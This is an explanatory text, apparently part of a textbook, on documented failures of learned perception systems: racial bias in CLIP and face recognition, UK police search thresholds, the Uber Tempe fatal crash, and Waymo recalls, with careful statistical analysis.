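*On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared CLIP models with the same design but different training data. The training sets included LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, a much larger collection of web images with English captions. The models were tested on 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt against a white background. The labels were OpenAI's seven offensive ones plus "human being".

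| Training data | ImageNet accuracy | All faces labelled "human being" | Black men labelled "criminal" | Black women labelled "criminal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million images | 75.3% | 13.4% | 20.4% | 22.1% |
| LAION-400M | 73.9% | 18.6% | 14.0% | 21.2% |
| LAION-2B-en (2.3 billion) | 75.4% | 9.4% | 77.4% | 41.3% |

With the larger LAION collection, the share of Black men labelled "criminal" was 5.5 times as high, and the share of Black women almost twice as high. The paper's statement that the figure for Black men "nearly tripled" refers instead to the average softmax score for "criminal", which rose from 0.22 to 0.65. A modest increase in scores can produce a much larger increase in errors if it lifts one label just above the others in many photos.

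The low rates for "human being" are hard to interpret because few people would caption a portrait "a photo of a human being". The phrase may therefore match photos of people poorly, whatever the model has learned about them. But the wording was the same for every model, so it alone cannot explain the differences between them.

The larger collection was also filtered less strictly. LAION's makers kept images that matched their captions closely enough, as measured by CLIP, and they lowered the required similarity from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger set. The share of captions that a language model flagged as hateful, targeted or aggressive rose from 0.298% to 0.344%. Birhane and colleagues suggest the looser filter as one possible reason, so their comparison can't separate the effect of more data from that of worse data.

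In a follow-up covering 14 models, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of the bigger dataset depended on model size. In the larger models, the probability of labelling a man "criminal" rose with the bigger dataset by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. In the smaller models, the same probabilities fell by 20% and 47%. The headline result of 2023 came from the larger model design.

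### Skin tone in videos of faces

*The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a study from Meta, examined animal labels more directly. The researchers had models label videos of 5,567 people from seven countries, using the 1,000 ImageNet labels plus "people" and "face". They counted a result as harmful if at least three of a model's top five labels were "pig", "cockroach" or any of 18 monkeys and apes.

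On average, 72.9% of results were harmful for people with the darkest skin and 21.6% for those with the lightest. With BLIP-2, a newer vision-language model, the figures were 44.5% and 6.7%. BLIP-2 gave harmful results less often for both groups, but the relative gap between them was larger.

The scoring rule inflates the overall rates. A model could correctly rank "face" first and "people" second and still count as harmful if its next three labels were monkeys. That would not be surprising, since there were only two general labels for people and 18 for other primates. But the rule was the same for every skin tone, so it does not explain why the rates differed so much.

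Lighting is unlikely to be the whole reason either, because for 245 people the result was harmful in every one of their videos. Face masks greatly reduced harmful labels, which suggests that the models relied partly on the nose and mouth as well as on skin colour. Larger CLIP models assigned higher confidence to their harmful labels but did not consistently give them more often.

### Associations in the training data

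More recently, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of such associations in the training images. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, they used automatic tools to mark 276 million people in that collection and label their apparent race and gender. Men and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern appeared disproportionately often with crime-related and negative content. How often each gender appeared with a given concept predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. That figure does not cover racial bias.

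If the associations come from the data, adding more of the same data should not remove them. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), a measure of representation bias stayed between 33 and 38 points as the training set grew from 1 billion to 100 billion examples, while ImageNet errors fell. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) found that increasing model size improved ImageNet accuracy in 25 of 26 comparisons, but on UrbanCars, a test of reliance on shortcuts, worst-group accuracy rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13.

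The choice of images made a larger difference. Models trained on a curated set of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7% on the worst group in UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for those trained on 2.5 billion unfiltered images. UrbanCars does not test offensive labels, but Clarifai's pornography filter also had a fault caused by a misleading cue in its training images. Its makers could have removed much of that fault by choosing different stock photos.

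## How are face recognition errors compared across groups of people?

Face recognition software judges whether two photos show the same person. Phones use it to verify their owners, border gates use it to check passports, and police use it to search millions of photos for suspects. Unlike the gorilla label, a face recognition error is a mistake about who a picture shows, and researchers measure it differently. The rate of false matches can be a hundred times as high for one group of people as for another, although some of the best systems show no measurable difference.

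### Classifying a face and matching two faces

A face classifier chooses from a fixed set of labels, such as "female" and "male", but face recognition has no list of people to choose from. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that a neural network trained on photos of known individuals turns each new face into an embedding. The software gives two embeddings a similarity score, which is higher when they are closer together, and treats the photos as a match if the score reaches a threshold.

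A face recognition network usually compares people whose faces were not in its training data. It has to tell them apart using what it learned from other people's faces, so it may do this badly for a group that was rare in that data.

The best-known figures on bias in face software come from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The study used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-type scale that helps doctors judge skin cancer risk. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The table gives the share of each group that the classifiers assigned the wrong gender.

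| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Across all the portraits, the error rates were only 6.3%, 10.0% and 12.1%, even though a third of one group was misclassified. Averages on Waterbirds hid poor worst-group accuracy in the same way.

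The African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones, which could have caused some of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at the 437 South African portraits separately, since these had consistent lighting and included both lighter and darker skin. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this group and made no other errors. Skin colour still may not be the direct cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that it may correlate with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data. None of the companies had described their training data.

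Microsoft and IBM released new versions within months. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had left out, had rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. So the gap could be reduced, and the companies that had faced public criticism had done more to reduce it.

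These figures do not measure face recognition. Grother and colleagues complain that people have widely cited such studies as evidence against face recognition software, which the studies did not test.

### Two error rates and one threshold

Face recognition can fail in two ways. It can match photos of two different people, or fail to match two photos of the same person. For a similarity score s and a threshold T, the false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR) are

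$$\text{FMR}(T) = P(s \ge T \mid \text{different people}), \qquad \text{FNMR}(T) = P(s < T \mid \text{same person})$$

A higher threshold reduces false matches, in which the system mistakes one person for another, but increases false non-matches, in which it fails to recognise the same person. Which error matters more depends on the use. If a phone fails to recognise its owner, a second attempt usually works, but a false match lets a stranger unlock it.

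Police searches compare one photo with a whole database. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for someone who is *not* in the database that still return a candidate above the threshold. If a search consists of N separate comparisons, each with the same independent chance of a false match, then

$$\text{FPIR} = 1 - (1 - \text{FMR})^N$$

With a false match rate of one in ten million, 1.8% of searches would return a false candidate from a database of 180,000 photos, and 85% would do so from a database of 19 million. This calculation is only a guide, because some search software does not compare photos one at a time.

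Most systems apply the same threshold to everyone, so small differences in scores can produce large differences in errors. Suppose the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve, and the threshold lies four standard deviations above one group's average. About 3 pairs in 100,000 will exceed it. If a second group's scores are one standard deviation higher, the threshold is three standard deviations above their average, and about 135 pairs in 100,000 will exceed it. The second group's false match rate is about 43 times as high, although the two curves largely overlap.

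Many academic studies set a separate threshold for each group, to give every group the same false match rate, and then compare only the false non-match rates. Grother and colleagues point out that this hides differences that people would encounter in a real system with one threshold.

### What the US government's tests found

Grother and colleagues work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory that tests software that developers submit. For their 2019 study, they ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from American police records, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

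False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. False negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. On the good-quality immigration photos, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. On American police photos, they were highest for American Indians, and also raised for African American and Asian people. Women had more false positives than men in every dataset, though this gap was smaller than the one between races. Children and the elderly had more false positives than middle-aged adults.

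Which groups had the most missed matches depended on the photos. On police photos, which follow a standard set-up, the software missed matches most often for Asian and American Indian people and least often for white and African American people. On the lower-quality border photos, it missed matches more often for people born in Africa and the Caribbean.

NIST keeps testing new algorithms. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000, then measures the rate in 50 groups defined by sex, five age bands and five regions of birth. It compares only people of the same sex, age band and region, who are the likeliest to look alike. For each algorithm it lists the best and worst groups, the ratio between them and several measures of spread. One of these takes the geometric mean X of the groups' rates and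 averages

$$\left|\log_{10}\frac{\text{FMR}_g}{X}\right|$$

over all groups g. If half the groups had a rate of 1 in a million and the other half 100 in a million, X would be 10 in a million and the measure would be 1, because every group's rate is a factor of ten from the middle. A perfectly even algorithm would score 0.

### Where the differences come from

According to NIST, false matches happen mainly because two people's faces are similar, and they occur even in flawless photos. Their rate differs between groups when an algorithm gives pairs of different people higher similarity scores in one group than in another. NIST gives under-representation in the training data as one possible cause. A network trained on few East Asian faces may not learn to tell them apart well, so it may place its embeddings of two East Asian strangers too close together.

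The best evidence that under-representation in training data explains these differences is that several algorithms developed in China reversed the usual pattern and had low false positive rates on East Asian faces. This evidence is indirect because NIST tests finished software without seeing the training photos, and Chinese developers may differ in other ways. But the low rates make it hard to argue that East Asian faces are inherently harder to tell apart. Under-representation less obviously explains the higher false positive rate among women, which held across algorithms and datasets.

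Missed matches have more to do with the camera. NIST mentions underexposed photos of dark-skinned people, overexposed photos of fair-skinned people, and cameras not adjusted for very tall or short people. Better lighting at a border gate could reduce the gap in missed matches, but it would do little about false matches.

### The British police database

British police use face recognition to search about 19 million photos of people in custody. The photo they search with may come from a security camera, a phone or social media. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The Home Office commissioned a test of the software, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, and published the results in December 2025.

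The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. Researchers photographed them in the style of custody photos and with ordinary phones and cameras, then searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photos, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. The volunteer was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for 3,914.

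The software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches where that person was in the database. Problems arose when the person was absent, because without a threshold the software still returns the closest faces it can find.

The table shows the share of searches that found a person who was in the database, followed by the false positive identification rates.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
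|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searching 10,000 times for people absent from the database would give about 4 false alarms if the people were White, 400 if they were Asian and 550 if they were Black. The figure would be 990 for Black women and about 40 for Black men.

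As the threshold falls, the ratio of the Black rate to the White rate shrinks from well over 100 to about 4, while the difference grows from 5 percentage points to 39. A ratio reported without the threshold and the two rates is therefore not very informative. The ratio at 0.80 is also very imprecise, because the White rate is probably based on a single false alarm. The rate for Black women comes from only 60 volunteers and could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. But the gap itself is very unlikely to be due to chance.

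The strictest threshold, 0.90, removed the false alarms but created a different inequality. The software then found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91.3% of the White ones and 86.9% of the Black ones.

As with flags for unfamiliar images, the chance that a candidate is right depends on how often the wanted person is in the database. Suppose the person is there in one search in ten, and the threshold is 0.80. Out of 10,000 searches with photos of Black women, about 994 would find the right person and 891 would return only false candidates, so a search that returns anyone has a 53% chance of including the right person. For White women the same calculation gives about 99%, though the results would look the same on the screen.

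The test does not measure how often these errors happen in police work. Its photos were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike many security camera stills. The real database is about a hundred times as large as the test database, so each search has many more chances of a false match at any given threshold.

### How police had the threshold lowered

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did, from an earlier review by the same laboratory. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to the council's documents, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match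 from 56% to 14%.

The figures don't show how many of the missing matches were correct, so that fall may be a smaller loss than it looks. Suppose 14% of searches are for someone in the database, and the laboratory's error rates apply. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 would then cut the share of searches that return a candidate from 42% to 16%, and nearly all the lost candidates would be false. With blurred photos, a higher threshold would also remove more correct matches, so the police complaint may have been justified, but they would need to count the correct matches they lost to show it.

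The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using, but the Home Office says that, at the police setting, the software finds the right person in more than 99% of searches for people who are in the database. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups were large.

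The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier. The APCC, which represents elected police commissioners, concluded that police had used the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

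Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the tested version came out in 2020 and that Cognitec has updated it several times since. The Home Office chose an algorithm from another company, Idemia, for a new national service. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, in a separate test, Idemia's algorithm found every person who was in the database and returned no false candidates for any group, over a range of thresholds.

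The Home Office planned to try the new algorithm in police work in early 2026, but it is unclear whether it has replaced the old one. In November 2026 the police inspectorate still found that the algorithm in use was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article on the inspectors' report.

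### Who ends up on the list

Police usually search a database with a photo of someone they have not identified. A false match harms the person in the database whom the software wrongly returns, not the person in the search photo. The two are usually of the same sex and ethnic group, so the harm to each group depends on whose photos police search with, as well as on the algorithm.

The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its results for a set of searches with the same mix of people as arrests in England and Wales. The table shows which groups the top false candidates came from when the wanted person was not in the database.

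| Group | Share of searches | Share of false candidates, no threshold | Share of false candidates, threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |

The threshold makes the shares more unequal, but it also means that only 13% of these searches return anyone. Out of 1,000 searches, the top candidate would be an innocent Asian man about 190 times without a threshold and 35 times with it. For Black women the numbers are 40 and 12. So a threshold can widen the relative gap while sparing people in every group. (The real database has a different mix of people from the test's, which would change the exact shares.)

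Officers' choices can add to the imbalance. Bot Mutiny also reports that ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people whom South Wales officers chose to check with face recognition in 2025, but only about 7% of the area's population. An algorithm with the same error rate for every group would still produce more false matches among minorities if police scanned them more often.

### Do the best systems have the problem at all?

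Companies that sell face recognition argue that critics have exaggerated these differences. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* relies on the 2019 study, and much of what it says is right. NIST found that the differences in false positives were undetectable in some highly accurate search algorithms, and the trade group counts six suppliers of such algorithms. Together with Idemia's later result in Britain, this finding shows that the technology does not have to produce unequal errors.

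The group also questions NIST's most extreme ratios. One of the most accurate algorithms had a false match rate of about 1% for people from Somalia and 0.07% for people from neighbouring Ethiopia. Ethnicity alone seems unlikely to explain this gap, and mislabelled records or different cameras may have contributed.

Its argument that the error rates are tiny in absolute terms is weaker. Its example is an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men, and it stresses that both rates are very low. They are low for unlocking a phone, but in a search that makes 1,000 comparisons with people of the same group, the chance of at least one false match is 63% for a Black woman and 10% for a white man, if the comparisons are independent.

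The group adds that such differences don't matter in police investigations, where the software often returns a fixed number of candidates whatever their scores. Grother and colleagues say this about the algorithm, but they add that the human reviewer is then what matters, and they cite evidence that people are often poor at comparing unfamiliar faces. When the person being searched for isn't in the database, every candidate the reviewer sees is innocent.

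### From a match to an arrest

At least one mistaken arrest has become known since the same trade group wrote that American police had used face recognition for over a decade without any. In October 2018, a man stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. The following March, a state police examiner searched a database of licence and police photos with a blurry still from the shop's security video. An expired driving licence belonging to Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft, was ninth on one of the resulting lists. The report sent to the Detroit police included a warning that it was only a lead and not grounds for an arrest.

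A detective put the licence photo in a line-up with five others and showed it to a security contractor, who picked Williams. She had not been in the shop during the theft and had only watched the video. Detroit police obtained a warrant, arrested him outside his home in January 2020 and held him for 30 hours on a theft charge, which prosecutors later dropped. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people based on a face recognition result alone, or on a line-up that directly follows one.

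The software put an innocent man on a list of similar faces, which a search without a threshold will do whenever the culprit is absent from the database. The investigators turned that lead into an identification. The line-up could not properly test the match, because the contractor had seen the video used for the search. A search also selects people for their resemblance to the person in the video, so an innocent candidate is likely to look more like the culprit than the other people in the line-up do. The detectives could have tried to find out where Williams was on the day of the theft before they sought a warrant.

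Other police forces have made similar mistakes. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes arrests in which officers treated search candidates as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest in the United States. Bot Mutiny reports that the inspectors in Britain found investigators who did not know that search results were intelligence, not evidence. Some users had also searched with blurred photos or photos of several people.

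Published counts of wrongful arrests differ because they cover different things. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) found that police in the United States had wrongfully arrested at least eight people after a face recognition match. There may be more, since police often don't disclose that they used the software. According to Wilding and Boffey, British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025. That count depends on the forces' own reports and leaves out people whom officers questioned and let go, as well as errors by live cameras that scan passers-by. No count of arrests would include Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime whom a live camera in London misidentified. He says that police held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

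## Why did a self-driving test car fail to recognise a pedestrian in its path?

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never labelled her as a pedestrian. A person supervising a self-driving car may have only a second or two to step in, and the operator in the driver's seat was looking down towards her phone.

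### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. The table follows the timeline in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

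| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
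| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's movement from its label and its earlier positions. Each label had typical goals. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, was usually expected to continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

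Every time the label changed, the software treated Herzberg as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions, which were the best evidence that she was crossing the road. At an ordinary walking pace, a person covers about 20 feet in the 4.4 seconds between the first detection and the moment the software recognised an emergency. Even when the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" lasted long enough to build up some history, the goal attached to it led the software to predict that she would travel along the left lane.

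The software planned to steer right around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. In such an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. The operator was supposed to take over, but the car gave no alert when the delay began.

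When the one-second delay ended, the software still could not prevent the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard to make a collision less severe, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked only after the collision. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, having slowed from about 45 mph mostly for a right turn at the next junction.

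Even without the one-second delay, the car would probably have hit her. Uber capped braking at 7 m/s² and let it increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that a car braking within these limits from 1.2 seconds before the crash would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. Uber later raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase to 20 m/s² per second, which would have reduced the impact speed to 20 to 25 mph.

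### No provision for crossing outside a crosswalk

Herzberg was about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The NTSB found that "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from the person's measured speed and direction, but only if it kept detecting the person and labelling them as a pedestrian.

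The report is less clear about why the software never classified her as a pedestrian. According to one passage, it failed to do so because she was not at a crosswalk. According to the later analysis, the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking, and the wrong labels came from the general difficulty of identifying objects. The second explanation fits the described design better. The report's description of the software does not cover the training data, so it is unclear whether people pushing bicycles were rare in that data.

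Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber also trained its operators for this with motorised dummies on a closed course. A person wheeling a bicycle across an unmarked stretch of road at night is a less common sight, but people cross roads often enough that rarity is a poor excuse for the car's failure.

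### Which part failed?

In the Tempe crash, the car's classifier mislabelled the pedestrian, its categories did not cover what the pedestrian was doing, and its planning software responded badly when the label was uncertain. A self-driving car can also hit someone because its sensors miss the person, but that was not among the causes in Tempe.

Radar and lidar detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away, and the car recorded no sensor faults. Video from the forward cameras shows her only in the last two seconds, so a system with only cameras might well have taken longer to detect her. The later labels came from lidar data, so this was a different kind of error from misclassifying a photo.

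The timeline shows the wrong labels, but the fault in the categories is less obvious. The software had a "pedestrian" label that fit Herzberg, but its design didn't include a pedestrian whose goal was to cross there. Adding more labelled photos of pedestrians would not have fixed this, although labelling her more consistently would have let the software use her movement instead.

The planning fault seems the most serious, because the wrong labels need not have been fatal. An object moving steadily towards the car's lane is a hazard whatever its label. The repeated changes of label were a sign that the software could not identify what it was tracking, yet the car did not slow down in response. If it had started braking 5.2 seconds before impact, when the label first became "other", a steady deceleration of about 2 m/s² would have stopped it before it reached her. That is less than a third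 of the permitted maximum. But a car that stopped for every unidentified object two lanes away would be of little use, so planning involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as detecting unfamiliar images.

Uber changed all of this before it resumed testing in December 2018. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked in an emergency even if it could only reduce the force of the impact. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. It also labelled her correctly, so the simulation does not show whether keeping her earlier positions alone would have been enough.

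The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The factory system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

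### The board's statement of causes

According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. The NTSB also listed three contributing failures by Uber's self-driving division, which it attributed to the division's inadequate safety culture: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's transport department did not oversee testing sufficiently.

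That statement does not list the software's errors as causes in their own right. The board expected a system under development to make mistakes, and it faulted Uber for not managing the risk from those mistakes.

The evidence against the operator is strong. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. The board estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

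But Uber had made such inattention more likely to go unnoticed. About five months earlier, it had reduced the crew from two people to one. It rarely checked the video from the cameras pointing at its operators, and it had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. People are very poor at watching for rare failures in an automated system, and they get worse as the system improves. An operator who had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode was therefore a weak final safeguard.

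### Driverless cars and school buses

In December 2025 the driverless taxi company Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some had passed stopped school buses with red lights flashing or stop arms out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, points to prediction and planning as the source of the problem. The cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus, but then drove on too soon.

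Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this fault, and finished updating the cars by 17 November.

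The violations continued on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus. Sending doubtful cases to a person only helps if the person answers correctly, and here the car would have done better to stay stopped. The NTSB had not determined a cause when it released this preliminary account in March.

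In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). According to the official record, planning caused the original defect, but the causes of the later incidents are still under investigation.

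Perception may have been at fault in another Waymo recall. In April and May 2026, 13 of its cars drove into motorway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, some by passing between cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. That wording leaves open how often each fault occurred, but the report says the cars in Phoenix did not recognise signs showing that the ramps were closed.

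### Finding rare events and handling unnamed objects

Developers find some rare events by driving and recording what goes wrong. Uber's operators used a tablet to mark unusual scenes, such as a stopped school bus, and odd behaviour by the car. Waymo found its first known case of the school bus fault by monitoring cars in service, and its engineers identified the cause after such events became more frequent. Both methods find a problem only after a car has encountered it on the road. Developers can also create rare cases artificially, as Uber and Volvo did when they simulated variations on the Tempe crash. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025) surveys ways of finding and generating such cases.

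Uber's later design used an object's movement as evidence regardless of how the software labelled it, including when the software could not identify the object. Waymo's remedy for construction zones addresses uncertainty more directly, by slowing the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available in these zones.

A company can also keep its cars away from conditions they handle badly. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed down and drove on. This was again a planning fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an interim remedy that restricts where and when the cars can drive if flooding is likely. The restriction works only if Waymo can predict the flood.

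### What do crash records say about safety overall?

Waymo reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. They were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, regardless of fault. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars had about 185 and human drivers would have had about 1,026.

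Those are the company's own figures, but insurance claims support them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance. There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers in the places where they operate.

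Waymo's safety record does not necessarily apply to other roads or other companies' cars. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Deaths are also too rare for a precise comparison with human drivers. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so at that rate human drivers would be involved in only about three deaths over Waymo's total distance.

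Crash totals can also hide a specific weakness, much as average accuracy hides poor results for the group on which a classifier performs worst. None of the school bus violations in Waymo's recall led to a collision, so they did not appear in its injury figures. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. That count would not have revealed that the software did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

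## Can learned systems acquire abstract concepts?

An abstract concept is a rule or relation, such as "same" or "inside", that applies across cases that look nothing alike. For example, a driver who has never seen someone wheel a bicycle across an unlit road can still tell that something is moving into the car's path, because "into the path of" applies to any object. A system with such concepts could handle some images unlike its training data, because the concepts would still apply when the appearance changed.

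The basic test of a concept is whether a system can apply it to examples unlike those it learned from. Someone who understands "inside" can apply it to a coin in a cup and to a village in a ring of hills. Concepts should also combine, so that a person who knows "triangle", "inside" and "circle" can recognize a triangle inside a circle without being taught that combination. CLIP only partly succeeded at combining known objects with known styles. Researchers can also ask a system to state the rule behind a concept, in words or as a program.

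These abilities don't always go together. Most people follow the grammar of their own language without being able to state its rules, and a student can recite a definition and then misapply it. A high score on a test of one ability is therefore limited evidence of the others.

### Same and different

"Same" is hard to learn from pictures because it has no appearance of its own. Suppose a training set uses 100 shapes, two to an image. There are 100 possible "same" pairs and 4,950 possible "different" pairs, few enough for a large network to memorise. The memorised pairs don't help with an image that contains a 101st shape, but a rule that compares the two shapes still works.

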